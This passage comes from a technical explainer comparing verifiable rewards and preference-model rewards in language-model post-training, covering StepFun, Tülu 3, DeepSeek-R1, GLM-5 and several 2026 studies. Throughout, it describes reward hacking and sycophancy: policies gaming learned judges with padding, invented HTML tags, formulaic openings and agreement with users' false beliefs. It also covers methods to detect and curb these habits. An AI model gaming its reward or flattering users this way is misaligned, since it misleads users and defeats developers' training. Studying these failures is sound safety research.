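Companies already train released models on more than one kind of reward. For example, OpenAI was already combining several rewards when it trained GPT-4o's sycophantic update of April 2025. OpenAI did not explain how it measures correctness or combines the scores, but its account is consistent with a weakness of adding scores together, where a new measure of approval can outweigh signals that had been working.

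The Chinese company StepFun keeps the signals more separate. Its *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model for text and images that first trained for 600 rounds on tasks with checkable answers. For most of these tasks, another language model compared the policy's answer with a reference. This second model could recognise equivalent answers in different formats, and it penalised correct answers that rested on faulty reasoning.

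The model then trained for 300 rounds on open-ended requests, from which StepFun had removed anything with a checkable answer. A preference model compared each response with one from a stronger model. StepFun also set the reward to zero if a response contained invented references or links, and penalized unjustified certainty and answers in the wrong language.

This design prevents a preference score from overriding a reference answer, because no prompt receives both. StepFun reports strong results, including on tests of open-ended writing, but no comparison that isolates the effect of the reward design. The split can also miss a response that agrees with a user's mistake. If the user mentions a false belief while asking for advice, the request is open-ended, so the response would go to the preference model. The gate would catch an invented reference but not agreement with the false belief.

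## The case for using correctness checks in place of preference scores

StepFun used reference answers where they existed and a preference model elsewhere. The argument for this split is that a preference model only approximates people's judgments, and training moves the policy towards answers that the model overrates. A program that compares an answer with a reference, or runs code on tests, should make fewer mistakes that training can exploit. On this view, developers should use a program wherever one can check the answer and keep preference scores for requests such as poems and advice. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes preference training as teaching taste against a learned judge, and RLVR as teaching judgment against a program.

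Removing the preference score matters most when the check is unreliable. In the earlier sycophancy example, adding an accurate fact check to the preference score cut agreement with a false belief from 30 to about 5 percent, and using the check alone would cut it to under 1 percent. If the check misjudges a quarter of answers at random, the combined reward raises agreement to 53 percent, while the check alone lowers it to 13 percent. Real checks can also make systematic errors, which a policy may learn to exploit.

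The drawback is that a verifier gives every passing answer the same reward. With a verifier as the reward in the RLHF objective, the best policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so it keeps the starting model's ratio of clear to muddled answers among the correct ones.

### One training step

Suppose a policy writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem whose stored answer is 42, and two of them end in 42. The verifier extracts the final number from each solution and gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the GRPO formula gives

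$$\hat{A}_{\text{right}} = \frac{1 - 0.25}{0.433} = 1.73, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{0 - 0.25}{0.433} = -0.58$$

Training then makes the two correct solutions more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. GRPO limits each update by ignoring any further gain once a probability has changed by more than a set ratio.

Every token in a solution receives the same value, so training makes the unnecessary steps in a correct solution more likely along with the useful ones. A lucky guess counts as much as a sound derivation. Over many problems, sound steps appear more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones, so training favours them on balance.

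The size of the update depends on how many of the eight solutions are right.

| Correct solutions | Value for each correct one | Value for each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

If a policy solves a problem 1 percent of the time, eight attempts will all fail 92 percent of the time, and the policy will learn nothing from them. Developers therefore choose problems by difficulty. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open Chinese model, describes selecting problems that an earlier model rarely or never solved but that stronger models could solve.

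### Tülu 3 and the name RLVR

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Researchers had already used answer matching to improve models' mathematics alone, and the Tülu team made it one stage in training a general assistant. They started from a model that had gone through DPO and kept the RLHF objective, but replaced the reward model with a verifier that gave 10 points for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. The roughly 30,000 prompts came from two sets of mathematics problems and from instructions with checkable constraints.

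The team also tried adding a reward model's score to the verifier's. The verifier alone worked better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the sum gave noisier results across the other tests. Their advice was "Do Not Use the Scores from RM". This supports replacing the preference score, but the experiment used only one task and a simple sum. Simple sums also did much worse than ranking within groups in Tao and colleagues' tests.

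Preference data was still useful. The team trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is older than GRPO and uses a second network, the value model, to estimate the expected reward. Training worked best when the value model started as a copy of a reward model trained on preferences.

The gains were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3 to 87.6 percent on GSM8K and from 42.0 to 43.7 percent on a harder mathematics set. Its average over all tests rose only from 64.4 to 64.8, and its safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. The 70-billion-parameter model's average rose by 0.1 points.

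Some runs of the smaller model reached 89.4 percent on GSM8K but did worse elsewhere, and weakening the drift penalty usually lowered the overall average. Training with an accurate verifier can still weaken abilities the verifier doesn't measure. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists other side effects, including models that abstain less often and are less well calibrated.

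### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek used correctness checks on a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, that was trained from a base model using only rule-based rewards and no example solutions. One reward depended on whether the final answer was correct or the code passed its tests. Another, with equal weight, depended on whether the reasoning appeared between the required tags.

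Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million in total. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The policy also learned to write much longer reasoning, checking its work and trying other approaches.

Guo and colleagues used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process. In an experiment by Tao and colleagues, accuracy collapsed within 150 steps under a learned reward, which is the kind of failure Guo and colleagues wanted to avoid.

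R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English, and the model did poorly at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in several stages, using both example answers and reinforcement learning. It also added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly less accurate.

The table shows scores in percent. In AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a language model compares the tested model's answers to users' requests with a fixed reference model's answers.

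| Model or stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| R1 after first example answers | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| After more examples, including general requests | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| After final reinforcement learning (R1) | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the AIME score by 15 points but had little consistent effect on conversation. The final stage mainly improved conversation. It used rules to score reasoning tasks and learned reward models to score general requests, with separate models for helpfulness and safety.

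That stage lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used general requests and preference rewards only in the last 400. Guo and colleagues found that training longer on the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. They say that dependable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that large-scale reinforcement learning on these tasks remains an open problem.

The large conversational gains may overstate how much people would prefer R1's answers. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, labeled the helpfulness model's 66,000 training pairs, rather than people. DeepSeek prompted V3 in Arena-Hard's format, so the final stage trained the policy on judgments much like Arena-Hard's. DeepSeek did take some care with the labels, for example by keeping preferred and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset.

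### What open-model developers did in 2026

DeepSeek's later report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), keeps rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check but drops reward models that output a single number. For other tasks, the policy itself grades answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answers. DeepSeek says this makes the scores highly robust and needs few human labels. However, the answers and the grades can share mistakes. For example, a policy that wrongly answers that Jupiter has the most moons may also approve that answer when grading.

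DeepSeek also stopped training one model on a mixture of rewards. It now trains separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming, then trains a single model to match the output probabilities of more than ten of them. This avoids adding a mathematics reward to a conversation reward, but the developer must still decide how much to weight each specialist.

GLM-5's developers used pass-or-fail rewards for mathematics, science, code and problems that require tools. They also built more than 10,000 checkable agent tasks, such as fixing real software. For general requests, they combined rules with two kinds of learned reward, outcome reward models and language-model judges. *GLM-5* describes the rules as precise but narrow, the reward models as steady in their scores but easier to exploit, and the judges as harder to exploit but less consistent.

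GLM-5's developers treat correctness as a prerequisite in general conversation too, because an answer with factual errors "can actively mislead the user, no matter how polished it may appear". They therefore use only correctness checks for reasoning but combine several signals for other tasks.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also found written criteria in the reports on Kimi K2 and Qwen3, two other Chinese model families, though developers often document such criteria only partly. In their 2026 reports, DeepSeek and GLM-5's developers agree on using direct checks for mathematics and code but differ on whether other requests still need a separate reward model. These reports can't show how much the verifiers contributed, because a finished model reflects many other choices.

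### Separating the prompts from the reward

RLVR and RLHF usually differ in both the prompts and the reward. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied these separately, using the same optimiser (PPO) and the same number of prompts (5,000) in every run. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with no drift penalty for 60 rounds of 1,024 answers per run.

The prompts came from three sources: competition mathematics, web questions on many subjects (mostly science and engineering), and open-ended chat requests. The first two had reference answers. A rule checked the mathematics answers. For the web questions, a small language model compared each answer with its reference. The preference model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored whole responses without a reference.

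Scores in the table are percentages. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, the AIME score is an average over three years' exams, and HumanEval tests programming.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, preference model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
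| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, preference model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, preference model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat with a preference model raised MATH500 scores almost as much as training on mathematics with a verifier, although only 4.4 percent of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. The chat-trained model also scored more than twice as high on AlpacaEval 2 as the model trained with the verifier, which scored slightly higher on the harder AIME problems.

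Replacing the verifier with the preference model made little difference on mathematics prompts. On web questions, the same change raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 12.7 points and changed mathematics scores by no more than 1.5 points, possibly because answers to web questions can differ in more than their final result, which gives the preference model more to reward. The preference model did slightly worse than the verifier on code.

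Training on more checkable data did not close the gap in conversational performance. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model trained with a verifier on 230,000 web questions, scored 30.3 percent on AlpacaEval 2.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. When Yin and colleagues repeated one run with a different random seed, most scores changed by up to about 2 points. The gap between 79.2 and 79.8 percent on MATH500 is well within that range, but the gap in conversation scores is far larger.

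The pattern also held in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. On MATH500, it scored 82.4 percent after mathematics training with a verifier and 81.0 percent after chat training with the preference model. On AlpacaEval 2, the scores were 35.6 and 63.6 percent, respectively. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct showed a similar difference in conversation, though all its gains in mathematics were smaller.

The size of the conversational advantage depends on the judge. The main results used Qwen2-72B-Instruct. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the same models, chat training still scored higher, but its lead over mathematics training fell from 31.3 to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and from 15.2 to 7.7 points on Arena-Hard. Length explains little of the lead, since AlpacaEval 2 already corrects for it. Correcting Arena-Hard scores for both length and formatting left a 14-point gap under the original judge.

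### Using both rewards in one training process

Yin and colleagues also trained on equal mixtures of checkable and chat prompts. In some runs, the preference model scored everything. In others, a verifier scored the checkable half. In a final set, they trained for a full round on one reward and then for a full round on the other.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
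| *Mixed prompts* | | | | |
| Mathematics and chat, preference model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Mathematics with verifier, chat with preference model | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Web questions with verifier, chat with preference model | 77.6 | 11.4 | 43.6 | 72.9 |
| *One after the other* | | | | |
| Mathematics with verifier, then chat | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Web questions with verifier, then chat | 80.0 | 14.2 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
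| Chat, then mathematics with verifier | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Chat, then web questions with verifier | 79.6 | 12.2 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

In the runs that mixed mathematics and chat, using a verifier for the mathematics half raised the MATH500 score by 2.4 points and lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 7.5. The mathematics gain is doubtful, because the second seed of the run with only the preference model reached 80.6 percent on MATH500. The fall on AlpacaEval 2 is too large for seed variation of that size to explain, but Arena-Hard hardly changed. For these runs, the team divided the preference scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's range, and other scales might give different results.

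Training with a mathematics verifier first and a preference model second gave the best MATH500 score of all the 4-billion-parameter runs. In the opposite order, mathematics training cut the AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2 to 52.2 percent, while training on web questions left it almost unchanged. The sequential runs had twice as much training as the others, which may explain part of their advantage. No run applied both a preference score and a correctness check to the same answer, so these results don't directly test Peng and colleagues' proposal.

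### Why chat training improved mathematics

Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong preference model may already contain information about correctness and sound reasoning. This fits the runs on mathematics prompts, where the preference model did nearly as well as the verifier without seeing any reference answers. If so, developers may not need a correctness check on every checkable question, and adding one to a good preference score may help less than it did with older models.

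The base model may also have had much of the ability already, and training may mainly have made it more reliable. The base model solved only 7.7 percent of AIME problems on a single attempt, but it solved 33.3 percent at least once in 32 attempts. The 32-attempt figure was 38.9 percent after mathematics training with a verifier and 36.7 percent after chat training. Training on only a thousand chat prompts raised the MATH500 score to 76.4 percent, and mathematics runs with almost no programming prompts raised HumanEval scores by more than 20 points.

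An analysis of wrong answers on MATH500 found that most of the improvement came from fewer reasoning errors, not better formatting. But it counted endlessly repeated text and restated problems as reasoning errors, so some of the gain could have come from the model learning to finish an answer properly.

The same kind of learning may explain why training with verifiers improved conversation at all. Before training, a quarter of the base model's Arena-Hard answers ran to the length limit. After mathematics training with a verifier, only 3.2 percent did. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, improved only from 20.8 to 23.3 percent on AlpacaEval 2 under the same training. Training with a verifier can thus help a base model learn to write complete answers, but it does little for the other qualities these tests measure.

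These results weaken the claim that mathematics needs a verifier, but only for small models and short training. Each run produced about 61,000 answers, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero, so the policies had far fewer chances to find errors in the preference model. The answers were also limited to 3,072 tokens, with no extended reasoning. R1-Zero's largest gains came with far longer reasoning, and these experiments don't show whether training with a preference model could produce similar gains.

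Yin and colleagues did not measure sycophancy or reward hacking. Their conversation scores come from language models that judge which answer is better, and such judges can share a preference model's biases. A policy could improve on both tests while becoming more likely to agree with a user who wrongly believes that Jupiter has the most moons.

The result may also depend on the preference model used, Skywork-Reward-V2, because its training labels already reflected some correctness checks. The team found similar mathematics scores with two smaller reward models, but both were trained on the same data. No run used a preference model trained on ordinary, unchecked choices.

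## The case for repairing the preference model

Skywork-Reward-V2, the preference model in Yin and colleagues' experiments, is trained with the same Bradley-Terry loss as the 2024 models but is far less biased by length and formatting. This improvement supports a third response to reward hacking, which is to keep the preference model as the source of reward and correct its faults.

The argument starts with requests that no program can mark, because no reference answer can settle whether a counsellor's reply was well judged or a short story was moving. A language model can mark such answers against written criteria, but Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, object that criteria reward only the qualities someone thought to write down. They argue that a preference model can capture qualities that are hard to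 list. They cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating language models' responses, even with a shared rubric. That finding is also a problem for preference models, which learn from the judgements of the same kind of expert.

The other part of the argument is that developers can find and correct a preference model's faults. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs of answers that one reward model had scored and identified six features it seemed to reward wrongly, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Fine-tuning three reward models against such features improved their results on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general accuracy.

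A developer can make repairs at different points, by changing the preference model itself, lowering its reward where it is uncertain, changing how the policy is optimised, or correcting the reward while the policy trains.

### Separating quality from length

An early repair gave the preference model a separate place to put length. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, trained a model with two outputs, a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$. The sum of the two has to predict raters' choices through the usual loss. A second loss pushes length out of one score and into the other:

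$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}} = \big|\rho(r^Q, \text{length})\big| - \rho(r^L, \text{length})$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The loss is lowest when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. A third loss keeps the two outputs from relying on the same internal features. After training, the developer discards the length score and trains the policy on the quality score alone.

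The table compares this model with an ordinary one trained on the same 22,000 pairs. Raters had preferred the longer answer in 66 percent of the test pairs.

| Measure | Ordinary model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of score with length | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy on all pairs (%) | 70.1 | 69.2 |
| Accuracy where raters preferred the longer answer (%) | 86.8 | 82.4 |
| Accuracy where raters preferred the shorter answer (%) | 39.3 | 45.4 |

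The correlation almost disappeared, and accuracy fell by about one point. But the last two rows imply that ODIN still scored the longer answer higher in about 73 percent of pairs, compared with 78 percent for the ordinary model. The loss measures correlation across answers to many different prompts, so a model can have a low loss and still tend to favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison best-of-N and GRPO rely on.

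The policies did improve. Eight college students compared answers from policies trained with ODIN to answers from policies of the same average length trained with an ordinary reward model plus a length penalty. The students preferred the ODIN answers at all three lengths tested.

Correcting a reward model's bias towards length can also create a bias against it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a correct answer padded to almost three times the length. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated their data to remove this bias, sometimes ranked the wrong answer above the padded correct one.

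Fein and colleagues' own repair needs no retraining. They average the model's internal activity over padded correct answers, subtract the average over concise ones, and scale the difference to a direction $p$ of length 1. Before the model computes a score, they remove that direction from its activity $h$:

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

The repair reduced the length bias in both directions without lowering accuracy. The same method also worked on a bias against admitting doubt. All five models had preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same wrong answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". After the repair, they favoured the hedged version on questions they had ranked wrongly and the direct version on those they had ranked correctly.

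The method did not work well on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, unlike length, depends on context and does not lie along a single direction.

### Learning which features to ignore

Both of these repairs require the developer to name the fault in advance. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a model meant to avoid this requirement. It compresses its internal representation of an answer into two parts, a "causal" part meant to hold what makes the answer good and a "non-causal" part meant to hold everything else.

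The score depends only on the causal part, which is trained to predict raters' choices while carrying as little other information as possible. A second predictor is trained to predict those choices from the non-causal part, while training also changes the representation to make this predictor fail. Another loss requires the two parts together to reconstruct the original representation, so that the model cannot discard information.

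CausalRM predicted preferences somewhat better than an ordinary model, with 70.1 percent accuracy against 67.9 on mathematics and 72.3 against 70.6 on dialogue. The difference was larger after reinforcement learning, when a policy trained with CausalRM solved 74.0 percent of mathematics problems, compared with 67.8 percent for one trained with the ordinary model and 66.9 percent before training. CausalRM's average score for preferred solutions also barely changed with their length, whereas the other models gave longer solutions lower scores.

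The team's test of "sycophantic bias" is much narrower than its name suggests. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 percent of the preferred answers in the training data and 20 percent of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, that answer was the preferred one 94 percent of the time. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. Compared with training on clean data, the ordinary model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7 points. The result shows that CausalRM can resist a fixed phrase that has no bearing on quality, but not whether it resists agreeing with a user who thinks Jupiter has the most moons.

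It is also unclear why the method works. Its losses don't identify which features are spurious. If raters usually prefer longer answers, length helps predict their choices, so the losses push length out of the non-causal part and favor keeping it in the causal part. The limit on how much information the causal part can carry may explain some of the benefit.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build the score from many separate factors:

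$$r(x,y) = \sum_k \theta_k\,\Phi_k$$

Here $\theta_k$ is how strongly factor $k$ is present in the answer, and $\Phi_k$ is that factor's weight across all answers. Both are non-negative, and training pushes most of their values towards zero, so each score depends on a few factors. The model represents both as probability distributions instead of fixed numbers, so a single model can estimate the uncertainty in its score. The team reports substantially less overoptimisation than with standard reward models. A factor for length could still remain if length explains many of the raters' choices.

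### Ensembles and the errors their members share

A preference model's score is least reliable on answers unlike its training data, and optimisation tends to produce such answers. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes a natural remedy, pessimism, which lowers the reward wherever the model is uncertain. The usual way to estimate uncertainty is to train several models and see where their scores differ.

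Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and size. They started with five language models whose pretraining on general text differed only in the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when two models with different pretraining seeds picked the best of 16 answers, their picks differed more than half the time.

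The team then combined reward models in groups of five. The simplest method takes the mean score, and a more cautious one subtracts the standard deviation from the mean, so that disagreement lowers the reward. Summaries chosen by best-of-N selection with a single reward model beat the starting model's summaries 85.3 percent of the time, according to a larger reward model. A group whose models shared a pretraining run reached 87.3 percent, and a group whose models were pretrained separately reached 90 percent. The choice of formula mattered less than the variety of the models.

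The groups still failed where all their members made the same mistake. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with about 8 percent in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much text word for word from the source. A policy trained for factual consistency left out numbers and wrote shorter, vaguer summaries, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong.

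Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the formula behind this limit. If $J$ models have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the variance of the mean score's error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Averaging five reward models with uncorrelated errors reduces the error variance to 20 percent of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 60 percent, and adding more models cannot bring it below 50 percent. In best-of-N selection, the bound on how far the chosen answer's score overstates its quality grows with the square root of this variance and with $\sqrt{\log N}$.

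Running several large models during training also takes a lot of computation. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) proposes using a single model that estimates its own uncertainty for each answer, and giving uncertain answers less weight in GRPO. This saves computation, but the model's estimated uncertainty can be low even when its score is wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that uncertainty estimates are often too low on answers far from the training data, and optimisation pushes the policy towards such answers.

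### Steering the optimiser away from sharp peaks

The drift penalty also limits what the policy can learn. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) let the policy drift further but steer it away from places where the reward changes abruptly.

Their reasoning is that true quality changes gradually, so two answers with nearly the same meaning should have similar quality. If their rewards differ greatly, the reward is wrong about at least one of them. A policy at a sharp peak of the reward produces many such pairs, while a policy on a broad plateau produces few. Training should therefore favour plateaus:

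$$\max_\phi\; J(\phi) - \gamma\,\big\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\big\|^2$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $\phi$ is the policy's parameters, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the method. The gradient $\nabla_\phi J$ measures how steeply the reward changes as the parameters change. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, and computes it again using the same answers. The difference between the two gradients shows which way the slope becomes gentler. In one set-up, the method lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is little compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

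The proof treats answers as points in a continuous space, but text is discrete, so the support for the method is mainly experimental. The table gives win rates against reference answers for the preference model and accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems for the other two rewards. All figures are percentages.

| Reward | Policy size | Before training | No regularisation | Drift penalty | Gradient regularisation |
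|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Rule-based check | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Language-model judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Gradient regularisation did best in every row. With the preference model, its advantage over the drift penalty was greatest when that model was least accurate. The differences were largest with the language-model judge. Although the judge was given the correct answer, unregularised policies learned to raise its scores by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags.

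The rule-based reward gave points for a correct answer and for the required format. Without regularisation, the smaller policy mainly optimised for the format, which was easier to learn. On a harder set of problems, accuracy without regularisation kept rising on the easiest questions after step 250 but fell on the harder ones. With gradient regularisation, accuracy rose on both the easiest and the harder questions.

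GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preference labels and also judged the resulting policies, so the first three rows measure how well a policy matches that model's judgments. They do not show whether the method helps when the raters are biased. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favour a plateau where the reward is wrong, which a shared misconception could create. If a preference model scores "Jupiter" highly in every wording, small changes to the answer leave the reward high, so the slope does not reveal the error.

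### Writing penalties during training

Baldo and colleagues take a different approach with Dynalize, which watches for reward hacking as the policy trains. They leave the preference model unchanged and subtract a penalty for each bad habit that a language model has noticed so far:

$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y)$$

$\mathcal{B}_t$ is the list of penalties active at training step $t$, and $h_j$ is 1 if the answer shows habit $j$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5, so one penalty cancels a lead as large as the one agreeing answers had in the earlier sycophancy example.

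Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 of the policy's recent answers, two from each of 16 prompts. It also receives their scores and whether each was above or below the average for its prompt. It then looks for flaws in the high-scoring answers, since the preference model already discourages whatever appears in the low-scoring ones. If it finds the same flaw in answers to at least two prompts, it writes a short description of the flaw to use as a penalty. A second pass rejects descriptions that repeat an existing penalty. A smaller model checks every new answer against the full list of penalties, and those that no longer apply to any sampled answer are removed.

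The team trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps of 512 answers each. In one task, it wrote a counsellor's next reply in a conversation, with a preference model trained on clinical psychologists' choices. In the other, it wrote short stories, with a public preference model trained on readers' choices.

Separate benchmarks tested the policies. In MindEval, the policy counsels simulated patients, and a language model rates the conversations from 1 to 6. EQ-Bench Creative Writing rates stories from 0 to 100. The last column gives the average preference score late in training.

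| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at step 200 | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, preference model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, preference model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

With the preference model alone, the preference score kept rising while the benchmark scores peaked and then fell, as in Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation curves. Adding penalties lowered the preference score but raised the benchmark scores, including their peak, so stopping the run without penalties at its best point would still have produced a worse model than the best one trained with them.

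The decline came largely from habits that are harmless in a single reply but become tiresome when repeated constantly. Under the preference model alone, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 percent. With Dynalize, the share rose in the same way until a penalty covering such openings was added to the list, and then fell. By the end of the ordinary story run, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

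Some habits spread to the policy's private reasoning, which the preference model never scored. The share of reasoning passages that named the internet forum the prompts came from rose from 1 to 59 percent. In the ordinary run, more than 90 percent of the final counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 habits on the counselling list, and the average was more than four per reply. In the run with penalties, the average was less than two.

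Most of the counselling improvement was in style. Late in training, the run with penalties led by 1.14 points on whether replies sounded natural and not formulaic, but by only 0.19 on clinical accuracy and competence. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and rated the conversations, which could have favoured Dynalize, but two other language models' ratings of the same conversations showed leads at least as large. No clinician or patient judged the results, and each comparison used only one run per method.

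The team also tested whether the findings could fix the preference model permanently. They built about 15,000 new pairs, each containing a high-scoring reply with none of the listed habits and a reply to the same prompt with at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 and retrained the model. Its accuracy rose only from 78.5 to 78.6 percent. A new policy trained against it declined on MindEval in the same way as before, even as its preference score rose.

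Most of the habits that Dynalize found in this run were new, such as one-word goodbyes and praise for the member's "useful" insights. A few were old, including asking several questions at once, so retraining had evidently failed to remove some of the faults it targeted. This is stronger evidence against one-off repairs than *RewardExplainer*'s success is for them, because *RewardExplainer* showed improvements on test pairs, whereas Baldo and colleagues went on to train a policy against the repaired model. The decline still occurred when the policy talked with a simulated patient for up to four replies, although the preference model could then see repeated openings in the conversation.

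### Faults that nobody notices

Dynalize can penalise only what its language model detects. Of the 35 penalties it found in the two main runs, nearly all concern style, structure or coherence, and none targets false factual claims. This is partly because stories are fiction and a counsellor's replies contain few checkable facts. But the method would also work poorly on a factual task, because it looks for patterns that recur across prompts, and a false claim about Saturn's moons would usually appear in answers to only one prompt. Agreement with users' mistakes does recur, but the language model would have to identify each mistake to detect the pattern. Shapira and colleagues' agreement penalty has the same difficulty, because it applies only when the user's belief is false.

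A language model that writes penalties can also build its own biases into them. One counselling penalty applies to replies that introduce an observation with a phrase such as "tell me if this misses the mark". Such a phrase may be padding, but it can also be an honest admission of doubt, which Fein and colleagues found reward models already undervalue.

Adding more judges would not reveal an error they all share. Suppose three reward models each give the Jupiter answer 1 point more than it deserves. Their scores would be identical to those of three accurate models scoring an answer that was 1 point better. Afrin and Shihab prove the general case: for any error that every judge shares, a different set of true qualities would produce the same scores, and so the same disagreements between judges, without the shared error.

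This objection matters less for the tasks Baldo and colleagues chose, because readers can see that every story has become galactic, and no reference answer exists for a good story. It matters most for factual questions, where the better preference models are already accurate partly because annotators searched the web or ran code. Afrin and Shihab conclude that detecting a shared error takes evidence from outside the group of judges, and they recommend two sources that work differently, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge. A developer who leaves correctness checks out of the reward would therefore still need them to find out whether the preference model is wrong about the facts.

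## Whether correctness checks are harder to exploit

Afrin and Shihab advise pairing a judge with an exact verifier, and DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rule-based rewards alone. Both approaches assume that a correctness check is harder to exploit during training than a preference model.

### Why a check is also a proxy

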